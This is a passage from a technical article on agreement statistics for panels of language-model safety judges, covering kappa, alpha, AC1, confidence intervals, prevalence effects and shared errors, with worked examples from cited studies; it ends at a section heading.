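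The weak step in AC1 is its estimate of how often judges guess, because it uses only the label rates. Two judges who agreed perfectly on a set that was half sensitive would get an estimated guessing rate of 100%, although their AC1 would still be 1. Gwet presents the estimate as an approximation that works best when one label is very common or very rare, which is also where AC1 and kappa differ most. With two labels, AC1's expected agreement is one minus Scott's (0.211 and 0.789).

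### Agreement on flags and on passes

A single coefficient does not show whether the judges agree less on flags or on passes. In the example, the two judges issued 240 flags in total, 160 of them on requests that both flagged. Agreement on flags is therefore 160/240, or 0.67. The same calculation for passes gives 1,680/1,760, or 0.95.

agreement on flags = 2 × both flag / (A's flags + B's flags)

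The figure of 0.67 means that, for a flag chosen at random from either judge, there is a one-in-three chance that the other judge passed the request. The observed agreement of 0.92 does not show this, because 840 of the 920 matches are requests that both judges passed.

Like observed agreement, these two figures include matches that would occur by chance. If the judges placed their flags at random, about 12% of flags would have a match. Correcting 0.67 for that gives (0.667 − 0.12) / 0.88 = 0.62. Correcting 0.95 for the 88% of passes that would match by chance gives the same value, which is Scott's pi. With two labels, the chance-corrected value is the same for flags and passes, so the uncorrected figures are needed to show how agreement differs between them.

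### More than two judges

With five judges, a request can have partial agreement, and Fleiss measured it by counting matching pairs, as in the obfuscation example. If c judges label a request and n of them choose a given label, then n(n − 1) ordered pairs match on that label, out of c(c − 1) in all:

agreement on one request = sum of n(n − 1) over the labels / c(c − 1)

A unanimous request scores 20/20 = 1.0. A 4–1 split scores 12/20 = 0.6, and a 3–2 split scores (6 + 2)/20 = 0.4. Five judges choosing between two labels can't score lower than 0.4, so reading observed agreement on a scale from 0 to 1 can make a panel look more consistent than it is.

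Suppose judges C, D and E join A and B, and the five of them now label the same 1,000 requests as follows.

| Vote | Requests | Agreement on each | Requests × agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 (800 passed, 60 flagged) | 860 | 1.0 | 860 |
| 4–1 | 90 | 0.6 | 54 |
| 3–2 | 50 | 0.4 | 20 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 934 |

Observed agreement is the average, 0.934. Fleiss calculated expected agreement by pooling all the labels, as Scott did. If 600 of the panel's 5,000 labels are flags, the flag rate is again 0.12 and expected agreement is again 0.789. Fleiss' kappa is (0.934 − 0.789) / (1 − 0.789) = 0.69.

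Young and Moody's panel had a lower observed agreement than this, at 0.904, but a higher kappa, at 0.767. Its judges used both labels often, so expected agreement was only about 0.59 and chance accounted for less of the observed agreement.

The name "Fleiss' kappa" is misleading because the coefficient extends Scott's pi, not Cohen's kappa, and with two judges it equals pi. Later authors extended Cohen's kappa to larger groups by keeping separate rates for how often each judge uses each category. Artstein and Poesio found that many studies that claim to report a generalisation of Cohen's kappa actually report Fleiss's coefficient. The two can differ when a panel has one unusual judge, such as Nemotron-3-Super in Young and Moody's study, so a report should name the exact coefficient.

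### Ordered levels and weighted agreement

Many policies use levels rather than a yes-or-no label. Two judges disagree less when one calls a request harmful and the other calls it dual-use than when one calls it harmful and the other calls it harmless. Splitting A's and B's flags into two levels gives a table like this one.

| | B: harmless | B: dual-use | B: harmful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
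| A: harmless | 840 | 45 | 5 | 890 |
| A: dual-use | 28 | 44 | 10 | 82 |
| A: harmful | 2 | 6 | 20 | 28 |
| Total | 870 | 95 | 35 | 1,000 |

Ordinary kappa treats all 96 disagreements as equally serious and comes to 0.56. *Weighted kappa* (Cohen, 1968) introduced a version that gives partial credit for less serious disagreements. Each pair of labels gets a weight for how serious the disagreement is, and the coefficient is 1 − Do/De, where Do is the weighted disagreement observed and De is the weighted disagreement expected by chance.

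A simple choice is to weight disagreements by 0.5 when the labels are one level apart and by 1 when they are two levels apart. In this table, 89 disagreements are one level apart and 7 are two levels apart, so the weighted total is 44.5 + 7 = 51.5. If each judge assigned labels at random but used each label as often as before, the expected total would be 136.2. Weighted kappa is therefore 1 − 51.5/136.2 = 0.62.

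Squaring the distance, another common choice, gives weights of 0.25 and 1 and raises the coefficient to 0.69. Giving disagreements between dual-use and harmful a weight of 0 and all other disagreements a weight of 1 has the same effect as merging those two levels, and returns the original two-label kappa of 0.62. The range from 0.56 to 0.69 comes entirely from the weights, so they need to be fixed before anyone sees the labels, preferably based on what the service does at each level. If the service sends dual-use requests to a reviewer and refuses harmful ones, confusing the two may matter less than letting either through.

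Weighted kappa does not show which category causes the disagreement, whatever weights are used. Warrens (2014), in *New Interpretations of Cohen’s Kappa*, recommends calculating a separate coefficient for each category when there are three or more. Each coefficient compares one category with all the others combined. In this table, kappa is 0.62 for harmless, 0.62 for harmful and 0.45 for dual-use, and the overall kappa of 0.56 is a weighted average of the three. A team revising the instruction would start with the definition of dual-use.

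### Krippendorff's alpha and missing labels

Fleiss' kappa requires the same number of labels on every request, which real panels often don't produce. Krippendorff's alpha allows the number to vary. It also handles ordered labels for any number of judges, whereas Cohen defined weighted kappa for two judges.

With complete, unordered labels, alpha differs from Fleiss' kappa only in how it calculates expected agreement. Alpha pairs each label with the others in the pool, never with itself. On the two-judge table this changes the result only slightly, from 0.6212 to 0.6214. The adjustment matters more in small samples. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives an example with two observers and ten items, where alpha is 0.095 and Scott's pi would be 0.048.

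When some labels are missing, alpha averages the agreement on each request and weights each request by how many labels it received. A request with four labels counts four-fifths as much as a request with five. A request with only one label is excluded because there is nothing to compare it with. In another of Krippendorff's examples, four observers assign 41 of a possible 48 labels to twelve items. One item has a single label, which is excluded, and the remaining 40 labels give an observed agreement of 0.80, an expected agreement of 0.22 and an alpha of 0.743.

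Missing labels can lower Fleiss' kappa even when no judge changes a label. Suppose a host's content filter blocks judge E in the five-judge panel on 40 of the 60 requests that all five judges would have flagged, much as a filter blocked GPT-OSS-120B on bluntly worded requests. Fleiss' kappa can use only the 960 requests with complete labels, and it falls from 0.69 to 0.55. Dropping the other 40 removes a third of the panel's flags from the calculation, which makes flags rarer and raises expected agreement from 0.79 to 0.85. Alpha keeps those 40 requests with their four remaining labels and comes to 0.67.

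*Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data* (Zapf, Castell and colleagues, 2016) tested Krippendorff's alpha and Fleiss' kappa on simulated data after deleting labels at random. With half the labels missing, alpha stayed within 1% of its true value, while Fleiss' kappa was off by more than 20%, partly because so few items still had every label. If five raters each miss half their labels independently, only about 3 items in 100 keep all five.

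Unlike those random deletions, a filter's deletions are not random. Calculating alpha assumes that the missing labels would have resembled the observed ones. This was nearly true in the example because judge E would have agreed with the others. If E would have passed those 40 requests instead, alpha would have been too high, and no formula could have recovered the missing disagreement.

For ordered labels, alpha uses a distance between each pair of labels in place of Cohen's weights. Krippendorff's standard distance for ranks depends on how often the judges use each level, so when most requests are harmless, dual-use and harmful end up close together. In the three-level table, the squared distance from harmless to dual-use is 79% of the squared distance from harmless to harmful, while the squared distance from dual-use to harmful is only 1% of it. Alpha with those distances is 0.64, and it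 barely changes when judges confuse dual-use with harmful. If that distinction matters, setting the distances by hand is better.

### How precise the coefficient is

A kappa of 0.62 from 1,000 requests is an estimate, and a different 1,000 requests from the same source would give a different value. The bootstrap is the usual way to estimate how much the value would vary. A program draws 1,000 requests at random from the set, with repeats allowed, and keeps all the judges' labels for each one. It then recalculates kappa, including expected agreement, and repeats the process at least a thousand times. The middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval.

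For judges A and B, the interval runs from roughly 0.54 to 0.70. With 100 requests in the same proportions, it would run from about 0.35 to 0.82, too wide to distinguish a usable instruction from a poor one. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 160 requests that at least one judge flagged. Adding 1,000 requests that both judges pass would hardly narrow the interval, so a trial set needs enough sensitive requests, whatever its total size.

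Software packages differ in how they resample, and some methods produce confidence intervals that are much too narrow. *Bootstrapping Distributions for Krippendorff’s Alpha for coding predefined units* (Krippendorff, 2006) describes a method that resamples individual pairs of labels and holds expected disagreement fixed. Five judges produce ten pairs per request, but the pairs are not independent, because one confusing request can cause disagreement in several of them. When Zapf and colleagues simulated this method with 100 items, its nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only about 60% of the time. Resampling whole items brought the figure close to 95%. Zapf and colleagues also advise against the standard large-sample formula for Fleiss' kappa, because its intervals missed the true value far too often.

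Resampling whole items still gives intervals that are too narrow when the set is very small. Hughes (2022), in *Toward improved inference for Krippendorff's Alpha agreement coefficient*, found this in simulated sets of 4 to 16 items, where each resample contains many duplicates because there are so few items to draw from. Hughes recommends a jackknife, which estimates the uncertainty by leaving out one item at a time. A single item can also change alpha a lot at this size. In Krippendorff's twelve-item example, removing the one item on which all four observers disagreed raises alpha from 0.743 to 0.857. Most panels label far more requests than this, but a breakdown by source or category can leave a dozen or fewer, as with JailbreakBench in Young and Moody's set.

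Showing that agreement is better than chance is a low bar, so in his paper on bootstrapping Krippendorff also calculates the probability that alpha falls short of a minimum chosen in advance, and suggests 0.800 as that minimum. This probability is useful to report, and it can be calculated with any resampling method. If a team had required 0.60 from judges A and B, their 0.62 would appear to pass, but about 30% of the bootstrap results would be below 0.60.

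These intervals account for uncertainty from the sample of requests but not from the choice of judges. Gwet (2008), in *Variance Estimation of Nominal-Scale Inter-Rater Reliability with Random Selection of Raters*, points out that the usual variance formulas don't account for the possibility that other raters could have done the work. For model panels, the choice of judges can be the larger source of uncertainty. Young and Moody's interval for kappa was about 0.02 wide, but removing Nemotron changed kappa by three times that much. The interval is a good guide to how much the same five models would agree on similar requests, but not to how much five other models would.

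### Matching the coefficient to the design

| Design | Suitable coefficient |
|---|---|
| Several interchangeable judges, unordered labels, none missing | Fleiss' kappa (Scott's pi for two judges) |
| Missing labels, or ordered levels with more than two judges | Krippendorff's alpha |
| Two particular judges, each with its own label rates | Cohen's kappa, with both rates |
| The same, with ordered levels | Weighted kappa, with the weights |
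| One label much rarer than the others | AC1 next to kappa or alpha, with agreement on each label |

For most panels, alpha is the safest default because it gives practically the same value as Fleiss' kappa when the data are complete and still works when they aren't. Cohen's kappa suits narrower tasks, such as checking whether a new version of a judge flags the same requests as the old one after allowing for a change in flag rate. That change should be reported separately, because kappa partly adjusts for it. S is less useful because, with a fixed set of labels, it rises and falls with percentage agreement. Adding 1,000 requests that both judges pass would raise it from 0.84 to 0.92.

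None of these coefficients is suitable for comparing a judge with reference labels. They treat both sides as equally likely to be wrong, so a missed sensitive request and a false alarm count the same. The detection rate and false-alarm rate measure those two errors separately.

The coefficients also assume that the judges answered the same question and did not see one another's labels. Their baseline is a set of judges who label independently and ignore the content, and any match beyond that baseline counts as agreement, whatever caused it. If two models learned the same mistaken association from similar training data, every request on which they repeat the mistake raises kappa. AC1 adds the assumption that every label that isn't a guess is correct, which is hard to defend for models that consistently misread a policy.

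Calculating several coefficients takes no extra work. *Computing Chance-Corrected Agreement Coefficients (CAC)* (Gwet, 2019) describes Gwet's package for the statistical language R, which covers Cohen's, Fleiss's and Krippendorff's coefficients as well as AC1, with optional weights. Because all of these are easy to calculate, a team may be tempted to publish whichever value looks best. On the 1,000 requests, it could truthfully report 0.62, 0.84 or 0.90. Naming the coefficient in advance prevents the team from choosing one by its result, and publishing the four counts lets readers calculate the others. For a larger panel, readers need every judge's label on every request, because vote totals alone don't show which judges disagree.

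## How rare categories change the coefficient

Two judges who apply a policy equally well to two sets of requests can have a kappa of 0.72 on one set and 0.13 on the other just because the prevalence of sensitive requests differs. Teams often fill trial sets with sensitive requests so that there is something to measure, but live traffic contains few. They therefore need to know how much the mix of requests raises or lowers kappa.

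### Kappa as a function of prevalence

Suppose two judges have the same detection rate, d, and the same false-alarm rate, f. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so that a miss by one judge doesn't make a miss by the other more likely, and likewise for false alarms. If p is the prevalence, each judge flags a share m of all requests:

m = pd + (1 − p)f

Both judges flag a share pd² + (1 − p)f². If they placed their flags without regard to content, both would flag m². The difference between these two shares is p(1 − p)(d − f)². Matches on passes exceed chance by the same amount, so observed agreement exceeds expected agreement by twice that. Dividing by the expected disagreement, 2m(1 − m), gives the coefficient:

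kappa = p(1 − p)(d − f)² / [m(1 − m)]

The table uses a detection rate of 0.90 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05 throughout.

| Prevalence | Requests each judge flags | Observed agreement | Flags that the other judge matches | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47.5% | 0.86 | 86% | 0.72 |
| 20% | 22.0% | 0.89 | 75% | 0.67 |
| 10% | 13.5% | 0.90 | 62% | 0.56 |
| 5% | 9.3% | 0.90 | 46% | 0.41 |
| 1% | 5.9% | 0.90 | 18% | 0.13 |

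When prevalence falls from 50% to 1%, observed agreement rises slightly but kappa drops sharply. In 10,000 requests at 1% prevalence, each judge correctly flags 90 of the 100 sensitive requests and wrongly flags 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Only about 25 harmless requests are flagged by both judges. The judges' error rates on sensitive and harmless requests are the same as at 50% prevalence. Kappa is low because most of each judge's flags are now errors that the other judge doesn't repeat.

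At this prevalence, the false-alarm rate affects kappa far more than the detection rate does. Raising detection from 90% to 100% would increase kappa only from 0.13 to 0.16. Cutting false alarms from 5% to 0.1% would increase it to 0.81.

Gwet criticised kappa using a similar model, in which each judge is equally accurate on both categories. Observed agreement then stays the same at every prevalence, while kappa falls to 0 as either category disappears. In real data, judges often share errors, which raises kappa above the formula's value. A set with a different prevalence also usually contains different kinds of requests, so d and f change as well. The formula is therefore better for judging how large the effect could be than for predicting a particular kappa.

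### High agreement with a low kappa

Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti described two "paradoxes" of kappa in 1990. The better-known one is that kappa can be low despite high agreement when one label dominates. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* includes an example in which two examiners gave the same yes-or-no rating to 53 of 60 eyes, or 88%. Of those matches, 52 were "yes" and one was "no", and kappa was 0.18. Changing the matches to 27 "yes" and 26 "no", with the same seven disagreements, raised kappa to 0.77.

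The drop makes sense because the original data give little evidence that the examiners can recognise a "no". They agreed on a "no" once and disagreed seven times. In the rebalanced data, they agreed on a "no" 26 times.

The other paradox arises when judges apply labels at different rates, which *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* describes as a lack of symmetry in the totals. Suppose two judges agree to flag 45 of 100 requests, agree to pass 15 and disagree on the other 40. If each judge flags 20 of those 40, Cohen's kappa is 0.12. If one judge flags all 40, kappa rises to 0.25, even though the judges now differ systematically. Scott's pi is 0.12 in both cases.

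When every judge gives every request the same label, expected agreement is 1 and kappa is undefined, because it becomes zero divided by zero. *Whose Safety?* (2026) had this problem with a group of papers selected for being about race, and reported observed agreement and AC1 instead.

### Two readings of the RedCode result

Kappa was slightly negative in all four of the collections where Young and Moody found almost nothing but requests for code. RedCode, a collection of 160 prompts aimed at AI agents that run code, had the lowest value. All five judges chose CODE for 100 of the prompts, and four of the five chose it for the other 60. The calculation is short:

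observed agreement = (100 × 1.0 + 60 × 0.6) / 160 = 0.850

expected agreement = (740/800)² + (60/800)² = 0.861

kappa = (0.850 − 0.861) / (1 − 0.861) = −0.08

Young and Moody call this a case of Feinstein and Cicchetti's paradox. They argue that kappa becomes unstable when expected agreement approaches 1, and that observed agreement is the right measure for such collections. Observed agreement in all four collections exceeds 0.80, which they describe as the conventional level for strong agreement.

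Kappa on RedCode is stable, with a 95% interval of −0.10 to −0.06. The raw agreement of 0.85 is not strong here, because judges who chose KNOWLEDGE at random for 7.5% of prompts would average 0.861. Such judges would also place two or more KNOWLEDGE votes on the same prompt about eight times in 160. The actual panel's 60 KNOWLEDGE votes all fell on different prompts, which gives a kappa of −0.08, the lowest that 60 such votes could produce.

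The meaning of those 60 votes depends on which judges cast them. If they all came from one judge, that judge applied the instruction differently and labelled 37.5% of the collection KNOWLEDGE. A version of kappa that keeps each judge's own label rates would then be exactly 0. Nemotron-3-Super is the most likely candidate because it used that label most often overall. If the votes came from all five judges, they were probably occasional errors. The two cases can be distinguished from the released votes but not from the pooled kappa.

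Young and Moody are still right that kappa is a poor measure of the judges' quality here. If RedCode contains no true KNOWLEDGE requests, every KNOWLEDGE vote is an error, and judges with independent errors have a kappa of about 0 whether they are wrong 1% or 40% of the time. The final labels also look secure, since every prompt received at least four votes for CODE. But RedCode can't be used to test whether the panel would notice a KNOWLEDGE request in this kind of material. Adding a few dozen, written in the same style, would make that possible.

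Young and Moody propose that future studies mark a collection as skewed when one category makes up more than 95% or less than 5% of the final labels. Researchers would then report observed agreement "alongside or in place of" kappa. Reporting both is sensible. Most samples of live traffic would count as skewed, so dropping kappa would leave them with only a percentage, and two judges that never flagged anything would score 100%. The 5% limit is also somewhat low, since kappa in the table above has already fallen from 0.72 to 0.56 at 10% prevalence.

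### Why pooling can raise kappa

Combining unlike collections can produce a higher kappa than any of them has separately. For example, two judges might flag requests at random, without using their text, at a rate of 98% in one collection and 2% in the other. Within each collection they would agree 96.08% of the time, as expected by chance, so kappa would be 0. If the collections are the same size, combining them leaves agreement at 96.08%. But each judge now flags half of all requests, so expected agreement falls to 50% and kappa rises to 0.92.

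A similar but much milder effect appears in Young and Moody's data. Their pooled kappa was 0.767. Calculating expected agreement separately for each collection, then summing observed and expected disagreement across collections, gives about 0.65. The pooled figure is higher because it also counts agreement that comes from telling one collection from another.

Some of that credit is deserved, because recognising that a whole group of requests asks for code is part of the task. But CySecBench's kappa of 0.664 is a better measure of how the panel handles difficult requests, since the pooled figure also depends on how many easy requests are in the set.

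Easy requests can inflate kappa in a safety trial too. Suppose two judges each flag half of 1,000 borderline requests and have a kappa of 0.50. Adding 1,000 greetings that both judges pass raises kappa to 0.67, although the judges are no better at the borderline requests. Kappa fell in the earlier table because the harmless requests added there caused false alarms, whereas greetings cause almost none.

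### When prevalence is not the explanation

A low coefficient on an unbalanced set can also come from real disagreement, as in the English safety ratings that Vishnubhotla and colleagues collected for Canada's National Research Council. Alpha was −0.04 for 300 responses about regulated advice and automated decisions, and 0.60 for 56 responses about violence and similar harms.

The published figures imply that the less common label made up about 15% of the ratings for advice, most of which were "safe", and only about 11% for violence. Alpha was still higher for violence, because the judges more often gave the less common label to the same responses. The low alpha for advice therefore doesn't seem to be due to a rare category.

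Claude Haiku 4.5 was responsible for much of the disagreement on advice. Across all six languages, it matched the other judges on 45% of the safety ratings, while four of the other five averaged about 85%. But removing Haiku would not have produced a reliable panel. The remaining pairs matched about 93% of the time, but their average kappa was still below 0.1. Those five judges rarely called a response unsafe, and when one did, the others seldom agreed.

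When a category is rare, its coefficient can depend on very few cases. When judges rated whether responses to English advice requests were refusals, agreement was 99.8% and alpha was 0.40. Six judges would produce both figures if they split three to three on one response out of 300 and agreed that the rest were not refusals. An alpha based on so few cases is almost no evidence of how well judges recognise refusals.

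### The dispute over AC1

In one example, two raters both label 118 of 125 cases positive and disagree on the other seven. They agree 94.4% of the time, but Scott's pi is −0.03. Gwet considers that result contrary to common sense and proposed AC1 partly because of examples like it. AC1 for the same ratings is 0.94.

One argument for AC1 is that kappa treats every label as a guess. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet’s Chance Agreement Model* points out that raters may label most cases positive because they correctly recognise that most are positive, and kappa makes no allowance for this. Another argument is that AC1 often varied less between samples than several forms of kappa in simulations cited by *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026). This stability helps when a sample is small and one label is rare. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering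 Systematic Reviews?* (2026) used AC1 instead of kappa because some of its data sets consisted almost entirely of inclusions or exclusions.

Vach and Gerke (2023) argue against replacing kappa with AC1 in *Gwet’s AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen’s kappa*. With two labels, the amount AC1 subtracts for chance equals the disagreement expected from independent raters, so AC1 rises as one label becomes more common, even if observed agreement stays the same. In their example, two raters each label 90% of cases positive and agree on 80%, the lowest agreement possible at those rates. Kappa is −0.11 and AC1 is 0.76.

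AC1 can also be high for judges that ignore the requests. Two judges that each flag 2% of requests at random have an AC1 of 0.96. AC1 is based on the assumption that every guess is a coin toss, so a judge that passes 98% of requests can't be guessing often. This is a poor assumption for language models, which can fall back on one label, though it may be reasonable for a doctor who is unsure about a few difficult patients. If every judge on a panel gave every request the same label, the panel would have an AC1 of 1. In Vishnubhotla and colleagues' study, GPT-4o-Mini gave the same safety rating to every advice response in all six languages, and it had written the original responses itself.

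Gwet also showed that AC1 is less biased than kappa when one category is rare. Vach and Gerke reply that the "true" agreement in that comparison comes from AC1's own model of guessing, so AC1 naturally comes closer to it than kappa does. They don't rule out a separate use for AC1, but they find it counterintuitive that it compares observed agreement with expected disagreement.

Prevalence-adjusted, bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK) is another common remedy. With two labels it is the same as Bennett's S, so it only rescales percentage agreement. It would be 0.77 for both versions of the ophthalmology data, whether the examiners agreed on one "no" or on 26.

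Kappa and AC1 can differ widely on the same ratings when one answer is rare. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026) asked people whether a document fully resolved a search query, and only 11.8% of the answers were "yes". Kappa was 0.41 and AC1 was 0.85, though both values correspond to an observed agreement of about 88%. When one person said "yes", a second person agreed only about 48% of the time, compared with 12% by chance. If a "yes" triggers an action, kappa is closer to what a safety team needs to know. People answering at random with the same frequencies would have had an AC1 of 0.74, so 0.85 is a smaller improvement over chance than it appears.

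The choice of coefficient can reverse a comparison. *Privacy Washing* (Brackin, 2026) used three models to decide whether pairs of statements in privacy policies contradicted each other. The judges were unanimous for 83.6% of pairs from newer policies and 81.4% from older ones. Kappa was nevertheless lower for the newer policies (0.48 versus 0.57), because "contradiction" votes were rarer there and expected agreement was therefore higher. AC1, calculated from the same figures, is higher for the newer policies (about 0.86 versus 0.82). The votes on the rare label give a more direct picture of agreement. Only 12 of the 32 contradictions that Brackin kept for the newer policies were unanimous.

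AC1 is useful alongside kappa because a large gap between the two is a sign that one label dominates. It should not replace kappa when the main concern is whether judges can find the rare category.

### Verbal grades and cut-offs

Many papers translate kappa into words using a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977. Values up to 0 are "poor", up to 0.20 "slight", up to 0.40 "fair", up to 0.60 "moderate", up to 0.80 "substantial", and higher values "almost perfect". *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch acknowledged the divisions were arbitrary but thought them a useful guide. Other papers use different words for the same values. *AdversaBench* (2026), which uses several judges to confirm failures in red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), describes 0.6 to 0.8 as moderate.

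These grades are even less reliable because they change with prevalence. Agreement between the two judges in the first table is "substantial" at 50% and 20% prevalence, "moderate" at 10% and 5%, and "slight" at 1%. A team could improve its grade by two steps just by adding sensitive requests to the trial set.

The grades are also unsuitable for AC1, which is usually higher than kappa. On Schmidt and colleagues' rare "yes" answers, the human raters' agreement would be "moderate" by kappa and "almost perfect" by AC1. *A comparison of Cohen’s Kappa and Gwet’s AC1* (Wongpakaran, Wongpakaran and colleagues, 2013) applied the grades to AC1 in a study of personality-disorder diagnoses. Vach and Gerke report that many researchers followed its example and want the practice to stop. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* also calls it inappropriate.

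Krippendorff sets stricter limits for alpha, normally requiring at least 0.800 and allowing only tentative conclusions from values between 0.667 and 0.800. These limits have a clearer purpose than the verbal grades because they concern whether data can support a conclusion, but they too become harder to meet when a category is rare. With a detection rate of 0.90, the two judges would need a false-alarm rate just under 1% to reach 0.80 at 50% prevalence, and about 0.1% at 1% prevalence. A live screen may need this stricter standard, but the team should choose it deliberately.

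A cut-off for individual judges also doesn't transfer directly to their combined label. In Schmidt and colleagues' study, a single person's grade had an alpha of 0.571, below Krippendorff's limits. The study relied on averages of several people's grades, which had a reliability of 0.802 on a different measure. Averaging helps most when raters make different errors, and a team can't assume that language models do.

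### What to report together

RedCode and CySecBench show why one coefficient isn't enough. The same five judges had almost the same observed agreement on both. The last four rows below are calculated from Young and Moody's published figures.

| | RedCode | CySecBench |
|---|---|---|
| Requests with all five labels | 160 | 1,814 |
| Observed agreement | 0.850 | 0.839 |
| Fleiss' kappa (95% interval) | −0.08 (−0.10 to −0.06) | 0.66 (0.64 to 0.69) |
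| Share of votes for KNOWLEDGE | 7.5% | 60% |
| Agreement on CODE / on KNOWLEDGE | 0.92 / 0.00 | 0.80 / 0.87 |
| AC1 | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| AC1 if judges voted at random at the same rates | 0.84 | 0.08 |

Observed agreement and AC1 are both higher for RedCode. The agreement on each label shows that the judges recognised both kinds of request in CySecBench but never agreed on a KNOWLEDGE request in RedCode. The last row shows that RedCode's AC1, though high, is no higher than random voting would produce.

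A report on a safety panel should therefore give observed agreement, kappa or alpha with its interval, and agreement on flags and on passes, both for the whole set and for each source of requests. It should also give each judge's flag rate, which can expose an outlier like Haiku, and the number of requests that at least one judge flagged, because the coefficient may depend on only a few of them. If the report includes AC1, it should give the random-voting value next to it.

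If the team added sensitive requests to the trial set, it should say how many and also label a random sample of ordinary traffic. Where reference labels exist, the team can use the trial's detection and false-alarm rates in the prevalence formula to estimate kappa on that traffic. A large gap between this estimate and the kappa measured on the random sample would suggest that the trial requests were unlike real ones, or that the judges' errors weren't independent.

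## When judges make the same mistakes

Shared errors raise agreement without improving the labels. The two judges in the last section each had a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. With independent errors, their kappa at 10% prevalence was 0.56. If they had made exactly the same errors, they would have agreed on every request and kappa would have been 1, but the second judge's labels would have added no information. In 1,000 requests, both judges would still have missed 10 of the 100 sensitive ones and wrongly flagged 45 of the 900 harmless ones.

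### Condorcet's jury theorem

The usual argument for majority voting comes from a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose a group must choose between two answers, one of them correct, and each member independently picks the correct one with the same probability. If that probability is above one half, a larger group is more likely to reach a correct majority, and the likelihood approaches 100% as the group grows. Five such judges that are each right 80% of the time would reach a correct majority 94% of the time, and nine would do so 98% of the time.

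Majority voting lowers accuracy when each judge is right less than half the time. Nine independent judges that are each right 40% of the time would reach a correct majority only 27% of the time. Judges that are accurate overall can still be wrong more than half the time on a particular kind of request, such as harmless questions that sound violent.

The theorem's independence condition applies within each true category. Across all requests, two good judges' labels will be related because both judges flag most of the sensitive ones. But among sensitive requests, a miss by one judge must not make a miss by another more likely, and the same must hold for false alarms among harmless requests. Language models can easily break this condition because their training data overlap and judges on a panel usually read the same instruction, including any gaps in it.

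### Error correlation and the effective number of votes

Measuring shared errors requires reference labels. For each judge, one records a 1 for every request it got wrong and a 0 for every request it got right, then calculates the correlation, r, between two judges' records. It is 0 if their errors are independent and 1 if they are identical. Suppose two judges are each wrong on 200 of 1,000 requests. Independent errors would coincide on about 40 of them. If both judges are wrong on 100, the correlation is:

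r = (0.10 − 0.04) / (0.20 × 0.80) = 0.375

Kappa between the judges' labels can't replace this figure, because it also rises when both judges are right. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) starts from error consistency, which applies the kappa formula to whether each judge was right or wrong on each item. The two judges in the opening example, whose errors are independent, give the same label to 89.7% of requests. Their kappa is 0.56, but their error consistency is almost exactly 0, because two unrelated judges with the same 94.5% accuracy would agree on 89.6% of requests.

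The correlation makes it possible to calculate how many independent judges a panel is worth. On any request, some share of the judges is wrong, and this share varies less from request to request when the judges' errors are independent. For k judges with error rate e and average correlation r, *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives a variance equivalent to e(1 − e)[1 + (k − 1)r] / k. For n independent judges it would be e(1 − e) / n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the effective number of votes:

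effective number of votes = k / [1 + (k − 1)r]

Nine judges with an average correlation of 0.391 provide 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.128, or 2.18 effective votes. Adding judges with the same correlation cannot raise this above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6. Five judges provide 1.95 effective votes, so the next four add less than a quarter of a vote.

The effective number measures redundancy and doesn't predict accuracy. *SynthAVE* (2026) describes a panel of 21 judges for labelling product data, some of them the same model with different prompts. Their average error correlation was 0.36, which makes them equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, yet the panel outperformed every individual judge.

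A safety panel needs separate error correlations for misses and false alarms. When sensitive requests are rare, nearly all errors are false alarms, so a pooled correlation would provide little information about shared misses. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) collected votes from 28 models on four yes-or-no tasks, including fact-checking and code review. They found that the error correlation could differ between items the models should approve and items they should reject.

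### Kohli's nine judges

The correlation of 0.391 comes from Kohli's study, which tested nine judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judges labeled 1,000 items from each of three data sets. For MNLI and SNLI, they decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For AlphaNLI, they chose which of two hypotheses is the better explanation. Each item also had labels from 100 people, and Kohli used the most common one as the reference.

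| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel accuracy | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% |
| Best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% |
| Panel accuracy predicted for independent errors | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% |
| Effective number of votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 |

On all three sets, the panel was much less accurate than predicted for judges with independent errors, and it was not meaningfully more accurate than its best judge. All nine judges gave the same label to 319 MNLI items, and 90.9% of those labels were correct, compared with 63.1% on the other items. Independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02% of unanimous items, but these judges were wrong on 9.1% (29 items). On another 22 items, all nine were wrong but did not all choose the same wrong label.

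Judges can make the same errors because some items are hard for everyone. To test this, Kohli grouped the MNLI items by how much people disagreed about them and shuffled each judge's errors within each group. The average correlation fell from 0.391 to 0.06, so difficulty for people explains only a small part of the original correlation. However, the items that are hard for models may not be the ones that are hard for people.

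Some of the shared errors were also defensible. Of the 51 MNLI items that all nine judges got wrong, 36 came from the third of the set on which people disagreed most. On average, 35% of the human annotators chose the panel's wrong answer. The same could happen with a policy that has a disputed dual-use category.

The study has two limits as evidence about safety panels. Language inference is a different task from labelling requests under a policy, so the value of r may not carry over. A team also needs reference labels to know which judge is best. The nine judges averaged 67.5% accuracy on MNLI, so the panel was on average 4.5 points more accurate than a judge picked at random.

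Verga and colleagues viewed panels more favourably partly because their main comparison was with GPT-4, which was not on their panel. Kohli says they compared the panel with its average member, which isn't quite right, since they also published each member's results. Their panel beat its best member on two of three question-answering sets, and only slightly. Both studies therefore fit the view that a panel is usually better than a typical judge but offers little improvement over a very good one.

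### Shared errors on safety data
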